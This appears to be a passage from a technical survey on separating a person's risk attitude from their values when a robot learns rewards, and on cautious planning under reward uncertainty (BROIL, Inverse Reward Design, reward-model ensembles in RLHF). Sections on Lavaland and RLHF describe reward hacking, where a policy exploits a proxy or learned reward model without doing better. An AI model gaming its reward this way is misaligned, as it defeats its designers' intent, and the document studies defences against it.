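The two models gave the most cautious driver similar weights, so the risk-neutral model had failed to capture that driver's caution by adjusting the weights. Another driver's weights differed greatly between the models. The risk-sensitive model put 0.07 on coming too close to the lead car and 0.64 on falling behind, while the risk-neutral model put 0.19 and 0.23 on the same two features. We would expect this pattern if the risk-neutral model had mistaken caution for a strong dislike of being close, although nobody knows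 the driver's true weights.

A learner can confuse risk aversion with values because the driver's behaviour depends on the average cost, which multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre by the weight of each feature. A driver who treats braking by the lead car as twice as likely as it is gives a collision caused by braking the same importance as a driver who minds collisions twice as much. But only the first driver also doubles the importance of everything else that can happen when the lead car brakes, such as a jerky ride. A learner can sometimes use this difference to tell the two apart. In a simulation with known weights, Singh and colleagues separated the probabilities from the weights using 200 demonstrations, and their estimates clustered near the true weights.

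The method is less helpful for separating dislike of risk from dislike of not knowing the odds. Singh and colleagues illustrate the latter with Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to bet on the known mix whether the winning color is red or black. A coherent risk measure can represent both this attitude and ordinary risk aversion, because an agent with a large set P may be unsure which distribution is right.

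The toss on the ridge road shows how the two attitudes can look the same. Someone who knows the toss is fair but averages only over the worse half of cases values it at 0 parcels. This kind of average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), and it is one of the coherent measures. Someone who has no idea of the odds and assumes the worst also values the toss at 0. Singh and colleagues count it as an advantage that one measure covers both attitudes, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict drivers. It is a drawback for Rob, who may know the odds on a road and needs to know how Alice feels about gambles with known odds. Also, the driver's doubt about the odds concerns the lead car, not whether the robot has understood the driver's reward.

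### What one environment leaves open

A learner can struggle to identify Alice's attitude to risk even when it knows the reward for every step. Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three tasks: inferring the utility when the reward is known, inferring the reward when the utility is known, and inferring both. They study the first, using their model of a person who maximises the expected utility of the return, and call the third the most interesting and challenging. They prove that many utilities can generally explain a person's behaviour in one environment, even when the learner knows that behaviour perfectly.

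In the parcel example, if Alice prefers the valley road's 40 parcels to the ridge road's even chance of 100 or none, Rob learns only that 40 parcels are worth more than 0.5 to her on the scale from 0 to 1. A utility that puts them at 0.55 fits her choice, and so does the square root, which puts them at 0.63. Now suppose a repair raises the ridge road's chance of success to 60%. Alice would switch to the ridge if she values 40 parcels at 0.55 but stay in the valley if she values them at 0.63, so Rob cannot predict her choice from what he has seen.

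Lazzati and Metelli prove several results of this kind:

- There are cases where two utilities explain the same behaviour in one environment, but have no best policy in common once the transition probabilities change. The same can happen when the rewards change instead.
- A policy can be almost perfect under one compatible utility and still fall short of the best by at least 1 under another, where the reward for a single step is at most 1. A robot that tries to imitate the person's attitude to risk can therefore do badly even in the environment where it watched her.
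- Two compatible utilities can also disagree by 1 about how much a policy is worth, so neither is safe to use for judging how satisfied she would be with it.

Watching the same person in several environments helps, because one utility has to explain her behaviour in all of them. If Alice also refuses the ridge at 60% but accepts it at 65%, the value of 40 parcels must lie between 0.60 and 0.65. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility becomes unique if the learner sees all the person's best deterministic policies for every possible combination of transitions and rewards. No one could collect that much data, so the theorem shows that the ambiguity can be removed in principle, but not how many environments would be enough in practice.

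Lazzati and Metelli also give an algorithm that finds one compatible utility. It starts with a guess and computes the best policy under that guess. It then lowers the utility of returns that the policy reaches more often than the person did, and raises the utility of those it reaches less often. On the answers from their 15 lab members, who had all faced a single environment, the algorithm worked fastest with very large adjustments. They explain this partly by the large number of compatible utilities. When they simulated several environments, fewer utilities were compatible, and the best adjustments could be much smaller.

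### Choosing questions that separate the candidates

A learner that can choose its own questions doesn't have to wait for informative environments. Cheng and colleagues developed a method for this, mainly for automated financial advice. They describe a person by a cost for each outcome and a risk measure that combines averages over different shares of the worst cases. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate descriptions, one of which is true. In each round it offers two actions with known outcome probabilities, and the person picks the one she considers less risky.

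After each answer, the learner computes the regret of her choice under every candidate, which is how much extra risk she would have accepted if that candidate were true. Candidates with a high total regret lose probability. The learner then asks a question for which the best choice under each of the two leading candidates would be a clear mistake under the other.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, any two candidates disagree about some question, so a learner that asks enough random questions becomes certain of the true candidate. In a simulation with 36 candidates and three outcomes, this took up to 5,000 rounds with random questions and far fewer with chosen ones. Cheng and colleagues doubt that anyone would answer even hundreds of questions.

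The 36 candidates combined three cost functions with 12 risk measures. All three cost functions used the values 0, 0.5 and 1 and differed only in which outcome got which value, so two questions about which sure outcome the person preferred would have identified the right cost function. The simulation therefore did not test the harder case from the start of this section, which the theorem does cover. In that case, the ranking is clear and the learner has to decide whether the middle outcome is nearly as good as the best one or the person just dislikes gambling for more.

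A more recent method needs fewer questions but assumes more. In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) take the losses as given and infer only the risk measure. Their "distortion riskmetrics" replace each probability with a distorted one, much as Buchak's risk function does. The family includes CVaR, as well as measures that depend only on how spread out the losses are. The learner asks the person to choose between two portfolios and sees a table of each portfolio's possible losses and their probabilities.

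Liu and colleagues also allow the person to make mistakes, as long as she chooses the option she really prefers more than half the time. In the version they tested, when two candidates disagree about a question, the answer multiplies the odds between them by about 1.22 in favour of the candidate that predicted it. If she follows her true preference 60% of the time, the logarithm of the odds moves towards the truth by an average of 0.04 per question. After 100 questions the average shift is 4, or odds of about 55 to 1. This agrees with their simulations, which used the share prices of 100 large American companies. In those simulations, around 100 questions were enough for a preliminary identification even at 60%, and at 90% the algorithm converged faster and fluctuated less.

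The method also gave reasonable results when the true measure was missing from its list. For example, it classified a simulated person who averaged over the worst 5% of cases as someone who averaged over the worst 10%, the closest option available.

These results do not show that 100 questions would be enough to learn both values and risk attitudes. Liu and colleagues note that Cheng and colleagues' method converges more slowly because it must identify more. Taking the losses as given also brings back the original confusion in reverse. If a client's utility for money is curved, this learner has to explain her caution as a distortion of the odds, because it cannot adjust the utility function. Both studies used only simulated respondents.

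### Asking in two steps

These results suggest a simple protocol. Rob first asks Alice to compare sure outcomes and works out from her answers how she ranks them. He then asks her about gambles over the same outcomes, with stated probabilities, and works out her attitude to risk from those answers.

The first step works because Alice's attitude to risk doesn't affect her choices between sure outcomes. Even the prospect-theory users in Tung and colleagues' experiment, who distort both gains and losses, always value a sure outcome more when its reward is higher. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, enough comparisons between sure outcomes determine the ratios of the weights. For instance, Rob could ask whether Alice would accept a two-minute detour to keep a pedestrian from having to step aside. Tung and colleagues point out that standard preference questions often show fixed trajectories.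 An engineer who uses such questions has already taken the first step, but has learned nothing about how Alice would choose when the robot can't be sure where people will walk.

When parcels are the only feature, Alice's choices between sure outcomes show little more than that she prefers more parcels. Her choices between gambles then give a single curve that combines how much she values extra parcels with how she feels about risk. Rob can use that curve as it is for gambles over parcels. He needs a second good, such as her free time, only if he wants to separate the two.

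The multiple price list is economists' standard tool for the second step. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce Holt and Laury's version, which has ten lines. On each line, the person chooses between a safe option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky option that pays $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher amount rises from 10% on the first line to 100% on the last. A risk-neutral person switches to the risky option on line 5, and a more cautious person switches later. The last line is a choice between a sure $2.00 and a sure $3.85, so it also checks whether the person understands the task.

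One list cannot identify the form of someone's caution. A person whose utility is the square root of the payment switches on line 7, and so does a person who values every dollar equally but applies the risk function p² to the odds. Rob would need to add gambles that these two people value differently, such as an even chance of 36 or 100 parcels.

Rob's question should state the probabilities because, as with the drivers, an unexplained refusal might come from doubt about the odds. If he asks Alice whether she would take the ridge road but doesn't tell her how often parcels get through, she may refuse because she thinks the road is worse than it is, and Rob would then mistake her belief about the road for an attitude to risk.

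Neither a cautious nor a bold answer is a sign of reward uncertainty. When Alice turns down a fair coin toss between 0 and 100 parcels, she gives Rob more information about what she wants, not a reason to doubt what he already believes about it. A cautious answer can narrow his posterior just as much as a bold one, and he may end up certain that she is very risk-averse.

### Do people mean what they say about gambles?

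The protocol assumes that Alice's answers predict what she would want when the parcels are real. Clatterbuck and colleagues review the main ways of measuring risk attitudes and conclude that hypothetical choices do not predict actual ones and that different methods give inconsistent results. Price lists are also demanding to fill in, and the order and range of the options may sway people's answers.

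This is a serious objection to the second step. It may also apply to the first, although Clatterbuck and colleagues' evidence is about risk. The obvious remedy is to use real stakes, but an engineer can usually afford them only for small gambles, and because of Rabin's argument, he can't safely extend the resulting curve to large ones. Alice will probably only ever answer hypothetically about large gambles, which are where Rob most needs guidance.

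Rob could instead watch what Alice does when she faces real risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues think such data can closely match the choices an agent will make on a person's behalf, as when an investment assistant has access to past trades. But using it brings back much of the confusion the protocol was meant to remove. A trading record doesn't show what she believed about the odds, and it may not show which alternatives she considered. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking the user about particular trades afterwards, which would fill some of these gaps.

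Broad questions may measure attitudes to risk better than elaborate ones. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a survey of about 22,000 Germans in which Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked people how willing they were to take risks in their lives, and got a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude. Answers to questions about traffic offences, smoking and choice of occupation were also informative, and predicted behaviour in laboratory experiments with real payoffs. Such answers are too coarse to determine a utility curve, but they could give Rob a sensible starting point and a check on the results of a price list.

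Rob should also allow for error in his measurements. Suppose Alice's answers put the value of 40 parcels at 0.63, but such answers are often off by 0.15 in either direction. The true value could then be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.78. At 0.48 she would want him to take the even chance on the ridge road, and at any value above 0.5 she would want the valley. Rob's reward uncertainty here comes from the unreliable questionnaire, and it would be just as large if her answers had shown that she loved to gamble.

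## How an agent becomes pessimistic about the reward

Rob becomes pessimistic about the reward only if his decision rule gives extra weight to hypotheses under which a plan does badly. Doubt about how much Alice values 40 parcels does not make him cautious by itself. If he thinks every value from 0.48 to 0.78 is equally likely, he can plan with the average, 0.63, and take the valley road as if he were sure of that number.

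### Planning with the average reward

The neutral rule is to choose the plan with the highest expected return, averaging over reward hypotheses as well as outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with one reward function, the average of all the hypotheses:

Σ P(i) × E[return under rᵢ] = E[return under Σ P(i) rᵢ]

where P(i) is the posterior probability of hypothesis i and rᵢ is its reward function. The two sides are equal because a return is a sum of rewards, and it makes no difference whether Rob adds first or averages first. The rule therefore ignores how much the hypotheses disagree. If crossing lava is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average is 0, and Rob treats lava like terrain that he knows Alice doesn't care about.

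Planning with the average can still produce careful behaviour. Suppose lava is worth +1 with probability 90% and −100 with probability 10%. The average is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so Rob will accept a fairly long detour to avoid it. He does this because the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. He is not being pessimistic, since he weights each hypothesis by exactly its own probability.

This kind of care depends heavily on small probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) includes a navigation task with grey regions of uncertain value. Entering one is worth −500 or −40 with probability 5% each, 0 with probability 20%, +40 with probability 30% and +50 with probability 40%. The average is +5, so a risk-neutral planner drives through. If one percentage point of probability moved from +50 to −500, the average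 would be −0.5 and the planner would go around. If the robot never met the terrain in training, only the prior can determine such a small difference in probability, as with lava.

The average also depends on the scale of each hypothesis. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) rescale every reward function they sample so that the squares of its weights add up to one. Scaling a single reward function doesn't change its best policy, which is their reason for doing it, but it can change the average of several. Suppose both lava hypotheses also give +1 for the target. After rescaling, the hypothesis that rewards lava has a weight of 0.71 on each feature, while the one that penalizes it has 0.01 on the target and −1.00 on lava. The average weight on lava is now +0.54, so Rob drives into it. An engineer who relies on the average to keep Rob out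 of lava therefore has to express all the hypotheses in common units.

### Planning for the worst hypothesis

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave their robot a worst-case rule so that it would respond to disagreement between hypotheses. The robot draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior and scores each plan under all of them. It then picks the plan whose lowest score is highest.

Once in the sample, a hypothesis with a probability of 1% can rule out a plan as easily as one with a probability of 50%. Its probability only affects whether it gets into the sample. A 1% hypothesis has about a 10% chance of appearing among ten draws and a 63% chance among 100, so a number of draws chosen for computational reasons also controls how cautious the robot is.

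The robot can pick the worst hypothesis once for the whole run or separately at each step. Suppose the short road crosses one cell of lava and one of mud. Under one hypothesis the reward is −10 for lava and 0 for mud, and under the other it is the reverse. The road's total reward is −10 under both, so a robot that picks one worst hypothesis for the whole run prefers the road to a detour with a total of −15. A robot that picks the worst hypothesis at each step counts −10 for both the lava and the mud. It scores the road at −20, lower than its total under either hypothesis, and takes the detour. The step-by-step version is more conservative because adding up the lowest reward at each step can never give more than the lowest total under a single hypothesis.

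Taking the lowest score for each state is practical because the result is itself a reward function, which an ordinary planner can use. The worst case for a whole run doesn't split into rewards for single steps, so the robot needs another method, such as linear programming.

In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited sample of hypotheses. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled hypothesis has an even chance of penalising each one. With ten samples, the chance that every terrain is penalised by at least one hypothesis is 99.7%. A robot that picks one hypothesis for the whole run may need one that penalises all three terrains, and the chance that the sample contains such a hypothesis is only 74%.

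### Worst cases need a reference point

Alice's utility has no natural zero, so adding a constant to all of a hypothesis's scores doesn't change what the hypothesis means. It doesn't change the choice of a neutral planner either, because every plan's average rises by the same amount. But it can change the choice of a worst-case planner. In this example, hypothesis A favours the short road by 1 point and hypothesis B favours the long road by 2:

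| What counts as zero | Short road under A and B | Long road under A and B | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 5 and 1 | 4 and 3 | Long |
| The long road | 1 and −2 | 0 and 0 | Long |
| The short road | 0 and 0 | −1 and 2 | Short |

All three rows describe the same two hypotheses. If the hypotheses are equally likely, a neutral planner prefers the long road by half a point in every row. The worst-case planner switches to the short road when the short road's reward is set to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a planner stays with the option set to zero unless the other is better under every hypothesis. The reference point therefore determines the robot's default when it is unsure.

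Inverse Reward Design tries three reference points. The first assigns the starting state zero reward under every hypothesis, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the hypotheses disagree strongly. The second assigns zero reward to the average features of the training runs, so the robot tries to encounter the same mix of terrain as in training. The third subtracts from each hypothesis's scores a measure of how much reward is available across all possible runs, so the robot looks for a run that compares well with the alternatives under every hypothesis.

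The training features worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because their test maps were similar to the training maps apart from the new terrain, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

### What happened in Lavaland

The main test of these ideas was Lavaland, a set of grid maps based on the story of Alice and Rob. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that maximised the proxy literally with robots that inferred a posterior and planned for the worst case. They measured the fraction of runs in which each robot entered lava.

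In the two simpler versions, the robot had features that identified the terrain. The first version tested side effects. The robot could detect lava, but the proxy had never been tested on it. The second tested reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test maps, one sensor identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target, so the second sensor could lead a literal robot into the lava. The cautious robot treated rewards based on either sensor as equally plausible, so it headed for the target that both sensors recognised. In both versions, it entered lava less often than the literal robot.

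Two harder versions had no lava feature. Instead, the robot observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target, and the cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as in the simpler versions. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to recognise the three familiar terrains and based the reward on its labels. All the robots did much worse in this version, partly because the classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target. Pessimism about the reward helps little if the output of the robot's perception doesn't show what is unusual about a cell.

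*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to a ground robot in a 3D simulation. If the posterior for a terrain's weight is too spread out, the robot gives that terrain the lowest weight it considers possible. Otherwise it uses the average. In all three test scenarios, the robot spent less time on dangerous terrain than related methods did, and in two it avoided that terrain completely. However, the method measures spread by entropy, which depends only on the probabilities of the possible weights, not on how far apart the weights are. A robot that is sure a terrain is good, but unsure how good, could therefore treat it as the worst terrain on the map.

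Lavaland could not reveal this kind of mistake because the only unfamiliar terrain was bad, and the experiment did not measure how much reward the robot gave up to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. Suppose an unfamiliar object is worth +100 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%. Its average value is +89.9, but a worst-case planner would avoid it because it considers only the −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should use its posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

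*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) measured how much reward is lost to caution. Liampas combined cautious planning with the kind of questions that Mindermann and colleagues use, and a simulated designer answered them. He tried worst-case planning with 10 and 100 sampled rewards, and subtracting the variance of the reward across hypotheses, multiplied by 1 or by 100. Subtracting the variance with a multiplier of 1 worked best. Even so, while the robot was still unsure of the reward, it took very safe routes and earned much less than it could have. The loss disappeared once the answers had identified the true reward.

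Liampas calls the problem "blindness to success", because the robot may ignore its goal and stay in states it considers safe. He also points out the more dangerous possibility that a robot with a large enough variance penalty would choose a harmful action because it is certain of that action's reward but uncertain of the reward for every useful one.

### Balancing the average and the worst cases

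Brown and colleagues regard pure worst-case planning as too conservative and planning with the average as too risky. Their method, Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL), combines the two. It chooses the policy that maximises

λ × E[performance] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[performance]

where performance is normally the policy's expected return under one reward hypothesis, and both the average E and the CVaR are taken over the posterior. The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the robot plans with the average reward, and at 0 it considers only the worst hypotheses. A second number, α, determines how many hypotheses count as the worst. At α = 0.95, CVaR averages over the worst 5% of the posterior.

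Suppose a shortcut returns 10 under hypotheses with a total probability of 90%, and −20 under the rest. A detour returns 5 under every hypothesis. The shortcut averages 7, so Rob takes it when λ = 1. If λ and α are both 0.9, the shortcut scores 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−20) = 4.3, so Rob takes the detour.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the detour returns 0 or 10. Its expected return is still 5 under every hypothesis, so its score is still 5. BROIL averages over outcomes before it applies CVaR, so it penalises only uncertainty about the reward. If Alice dislikes the coin toss, BROIL accounts for that only if the returns already reflect her dislike. Brown and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their work with methods that try to match a demonstrator's attitude to outcome risk, like the one in the driving study.

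Averaging over outcomes before taking the worst case over hypotheses can even lead a robot to choose its action at random. Suppose repairing a machine has a reward of -10 under one hypothesis and 0 under another, while leaving it alone has a reward of 0 under the first and -10 under the second. Either action has a worst case of -10. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between them, its expected reward is -5 under both hypotheses, which is a better worst case.

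In Brown and colleagues' first experiment, a factory machine aged through four states, and the robot could replace parts or do nothing. The cost of doing nothing was low on average but had a small chance of being very high, especially for older machines. The robot used 2,000 sampled reward functions and an α of 0.99, so CVaR covered the worst 20. At λ = 1 it never replaced parts. At lower values it sometimes chose at random whether to replace them, and at λ = 0 it chose at random in the second and third states and always replaced them in the fourth. Giving up a little expected return greatly improved the worst cases.

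The second experiment shows that the reference point still matters. The robot saw one demonstration on a grid of red and white cells. The demonstration suggested that red was worse than white, but not by how much, and it did not cover the top right of the grid. Brown and colleagues measured performance in two ways, as the policy's expected return and as its advantage over the demonstrator. At λ = 0, the robot that used expected return took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. The robot that used advantage over the demonstrator avoided red completely, because the demonstrator had visited only white cells.

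Both versions of BROIL did better than two earlier methods, one that ignored risk and one that planned for an adversarial reward. But Brown and colleagues evaluated all the policies on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised for, which gave BROIL an advantage. The experiment shows that BROIL finds good compromises for a given posterior, but it doesn't show that those compromises suit a real demonstrator.

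### Does pessimism make a robot timid?

Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to robots whose movements vary continuously and that have no advance model of how their environment works. The robot runs its current policy, scores those runs under every reward hypothesis and averages the scores for each hypothesis. It then adjusts the policy to raise these averages, giving extra weight to the hypotheses with the lowest ones. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, a hypothesis in the worst 5% counts six times as much as an equally likely one outside it.

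They used those settings for TrashBot, a simulated robot that should collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of the grey region around it. The robot learned from three comparisons between pairs of human demonstrations. The cautious robot collected an average of 8.4 pieces in 100 steps, while the best of the five other methods collected 3.4. A robot that used the same kind of posterior but planned with the average reward collected 1.6.

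Pessimism made this robot more active. The average reward gave about as much weight to being in the white area as to picking up rubbish, so a neutral robot had little reason to collect any. Some of the hypotheses gave the white area a negative weight, so idling there did badly under them, and the cautious robot had to collect rubbish to do well under every hypothesis. Pessimism makes a robot less active only when inaction is the option that looks acceptable under every hypothesis.

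The results also suggest that caution about outcomes does not replace caution about the reward. One of the other methods used CVaR to guard against unlucky runs under a single learned reward, and it collected only 1.1 pieces.

In a second task, a robot arm had to reach a target without knowing whether a nearby region was good or bad, because no demonstration had entered it. Its posterior weights ranged from −1 to +1, with a positive average. Out of 200 steps, the neutral robot spent an average of 13.5 in the region and the cautious robot spent 1.7. The cautious robot still reached the target and spent 102.0 steps there, compared with 94.5 for the neutral robot, although these figures varied widely between episodes. In the Atari game *Boxing*, the cautious agent landed 23.9 more punches than it took on average, and no other method averaged more than 1.7.

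These gains depended on choosing a suitable λ. Javed and colleagues used 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.15 for the arm and 0.3 for *Boxing*, and for TrashBot and *Boxing* they reported the value that worked best. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't pick λ that way. Very low values also made training unstable. In the task with the grey regions, the policy trained at λ = 0 had a worse average return and CVaR than the one trained at 0.2.

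### Disagreement between learned reward models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a reward model that predicts people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to get high scores from it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With enough training, the language model can find responses that score well without being any better.

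A single score doesn't show how uncertain it is. One remedy is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman.

The simplest cautious rule is to use the lowest of the scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that this prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward, but that it can be so conservative that it reduces performance. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the same rule to a method that trains language models on preferences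 without a separate reward model. A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are all limits or approximations of one formula:

cautious reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where r is the uncertain score and the average E is over the reward models. As β grows, the result approaches the average score, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

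For other distributions, the variance rule is only an approximation, and it can be badly inaccurate. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The average is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Full formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a score far below −2, although no model rates the response that low. Hahami and colleagues call this over-pessimistic because no weighting of the ten models could justify it. They still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, which contain too little information to estimate the distribution's finer shape. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

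Their formula is also the certainty equivalent for someone with an exponential utility function. So the same calculation describes Alice's risk aversion when it averages over outcomes, and an agent's pessimism about the reward when it averages over reward models.

These rules also differ from BROIL in that they lower each response's score separately, and training averages over responses afterward. Suppose a language model gives two responses equally often, and one reward model scores them 1 and 0 while another scores them 0 and 1. Taking the lowest score for each response gives the policy a score of 0. Averaging over responses first gives 0.5 under both reward models. These rules are therefore more conservative, for the same reason that the step-by-step worst case was in Lavaland.

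Banerjee and colleagues found no sign that such penalties made language models too cautious in practice. They penalised the language model more for moving away from its original behaviour on responses where the reward models disagreed, rather than subtracting the variance from the score. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2 with this method and 80 with the standard one, and used a larger reward model to judge true quality. Only 5% of the cautious copies did worse than the original model, compared with 29% of the others. The average rewards, 0.34 and 0.31, were not statistically significantly different.

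The method also reduced the risk of doing worse than the original in six tests with two newer models, by 5 to 29 percentage points, again with no significant change in average reward. However, the uncertainty in those tests came from asking a language model how widely a diverse population would disagree about a text's aesthetic value, which is different from doubt about what one designer wants.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead penalised unfamiliar responses, using only one reward model. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and used its prediction error to measure uncertainty. A language model then wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the method picked the one with the best score after the penalty. On a set of school mathematics problems, choosing among 512 answers gave 81.1% accuracy with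 the penalty and 71.5% without it.

They also varied the weight on the penalty from 0, which uses only the reward model, to 1, which uses only the penalty. Accuracy rose from 71.2% at 0 to 81.0% at 0.8, then fell slightly to 79.8% at 1, the only sign of excessive caution on these problems. On a harder and more varied set of problems, the reward model was so unreliable that the penalty alone did best, with 22.1% accuracy against 11.0% for the combination and 1.7% for the reward model alone.

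These tests favour caution, much as Lavaland did, because the unfamiliar responses that the reward model scored highly were often wrong. Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with a correct answer in the expected format that beats a long, wrong answer in an unexpected one. Like the pot of gold, a brilliant answer in an unfamiliar style would incur the same penalty. A penalty based on disagreement between reward models has the opposite weakness, because it disappears when all the models make the same mistake.

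Caution during one stage of training can also cause problems in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data exploited their reward more when training continued on new responses. In that study, caution meant staying close to a reference model, and the researchers used disagreement among three reward models to investigate why it failed.

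## One decision rule that keeps the two attitudes apart

The same exponential formula can express both attitudes, so an engineer who wants Rob to have both has to separate them by applying them at different steps of the calculation, not just by choosing two formulas. Economists have a rule that does this, which they developed for people who don't know the odds of a bet.

### Two curves in one formula

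Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, value a plan at

Σ P(π) × φ(E_π[u(outcome)])

where each π is one possible set of odds, P(π) is the probability that those odds are the right ones, and E_π is the average under them. The decision-maker first works out the plan's expected utility under each π, using her ordinary utility u. She then puts each result through a second increasing function, φ, and averages again.

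The curvature of u represents her attitude to risk, as in ordinary expected utility theory, and the curvature of φ represents her attitude to not knowing the odds. If φ is linear, she acts as if she had merged all the possible odds into a single set of odds. If φ is concave, a plan loses value when its expected utility varies from one π to another. The more sharply φ bends, the closer she comes to judging each plan by its worst-case expected utility.

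Klibanoff and colleagues motivate the model with an example based on Ellsberg's. A prize depends on which of three events happens. Event A has a probability of 1/3, and nobody knows how the other 2/3 splits between B and C. Someone may prefer betting on A to betting on B, but also prefer betting on "B or C" to "A or C". No single set of odds fits both choices, because the first implies that B is less likely than A and the second that B is more likely.

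The two curves can explain her choices. Suppose winning has utility 1, φ is the square root, and she thinks the remaining 2/3 probability is equally likely to belong entirely to B or entirely to C. The bet on A scores √(1/3) = 0.58, and the bet on B scores ½√(2/3) + ½√0 = 0.41. The bet on "B or C" scores √(2/3) = 0.82, and the bet on "A or C" scores ½√(1/3) + ½√1 = 0.79. In each pair she prefers the bet whose odds she knows.

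The utility u describes the designer's choices between lotteries with known odds, and the utility v describes her choices between bets on which set of odds is right. Klibanoff and colleagues assume that she treats any plan as such a bet, which pays the plan's certainty equivalent under whichever odds turn out to be right. Under that assumption, φ is the function that turns u into v. It is concave exactly when v is more concave than u, which means she is more cautious about which odds are right than about a lottery with known odds.

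In their example, a manager puts a 20% chance on one expert being the best informed. She might regard that 20% as a much poorer guess than the 20% in a lottery, and so act more cautiously on it.

An older rule scores each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of possible odds. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that under this rule, a larger set can mean more doubt, more caution or both. In their model, P represents the doubt and φ the caution, so an engineer can change one without changing the other.

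### From unknown odds to unknown rewards

Applying this model to Rob is an adaptation. In the original, the utility is fixed and the odds are in doubt. Rob may know the odds perfectly well and be in doubt about the utility. The adapted formula is

value of a plan = Σ P(h) × φ(E[u_h(outcome)])

where h is a reward hypothesis, P(h) is its posterior probability, and u_h is Alice's utility if h is true. This is a two-layer rule: Rob averages utility over outcomes within each hypothesis, and only then applies caution across hypotheses. BROIL has the same structure, with CVaR doing the work of φ.

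The original theorem does not quite cover this case. Klibanoff and colleagues allow the doubt to concern events other than the odds themselves, such as "expert A is the best informed", but only if these events don't directly affect the payoffs. Here the doubt is about whether Alice minds something, which affects how good the result is for her.

One way round this is to describe outcomes more fully, so that "36 parcels and an annoyed Alice" and "36 parcels and a contented Alice" are separate outcomes. The hypotheses then differ only in the odds of these outcomes, and a single utility covers them all. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) object to moves of this kind in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*. They argue that if a description of the world includes how good things are, it also fixes the utilities, which undermines a theory that treats beliefs and values as independent. They are concerned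 with uncertainty about value in general, including moral value. The move seems more acceptable for Rob, because whether Alice is annoyed is a fact about her that she can report.

A second, harder problem is that the axioms describe one person, whose choices reveal both u and φ. Rob gets u from Alice, but the model does not specify where he should get φ. The formula is therefore a design borrowed from economics, and the theorem does not show that a rational robot must use it.

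### A route across a garden

Suppose Alice's utility is again the square root of the number of parcels delivered. Route A delivers 49 parcels for certain, which has a utility of 7. Route B delivers 36 or 100 at even odds, for an expected utility of ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8. But route B crosses a garden, and Rob thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice minds. If she does, crossing it lowers her utility by 4, so route B's expected utility falls to 4.

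If φ is linear, route B is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, which is more than route A's 7, so Rob crosses the garden. If φ is the natural logarithm, route B scores 0.8 × ln 8 + 0.2 × ln 4 = 1.941 and route A scores ln 7 = 1.946, so he narrowly prefers route A. With the logarithmic φ, route B is as good as a sure utility of 6.96.

The difference also appears in how much doubt Rob tolerates. When he averages, he avoids the garden only if the chance that Alice minds is above 25%. When he uses the logarithm, he avoids it if that chance is above about 19%. If he planned for the worst hypothesis, he would avoid it at any chance above zero.

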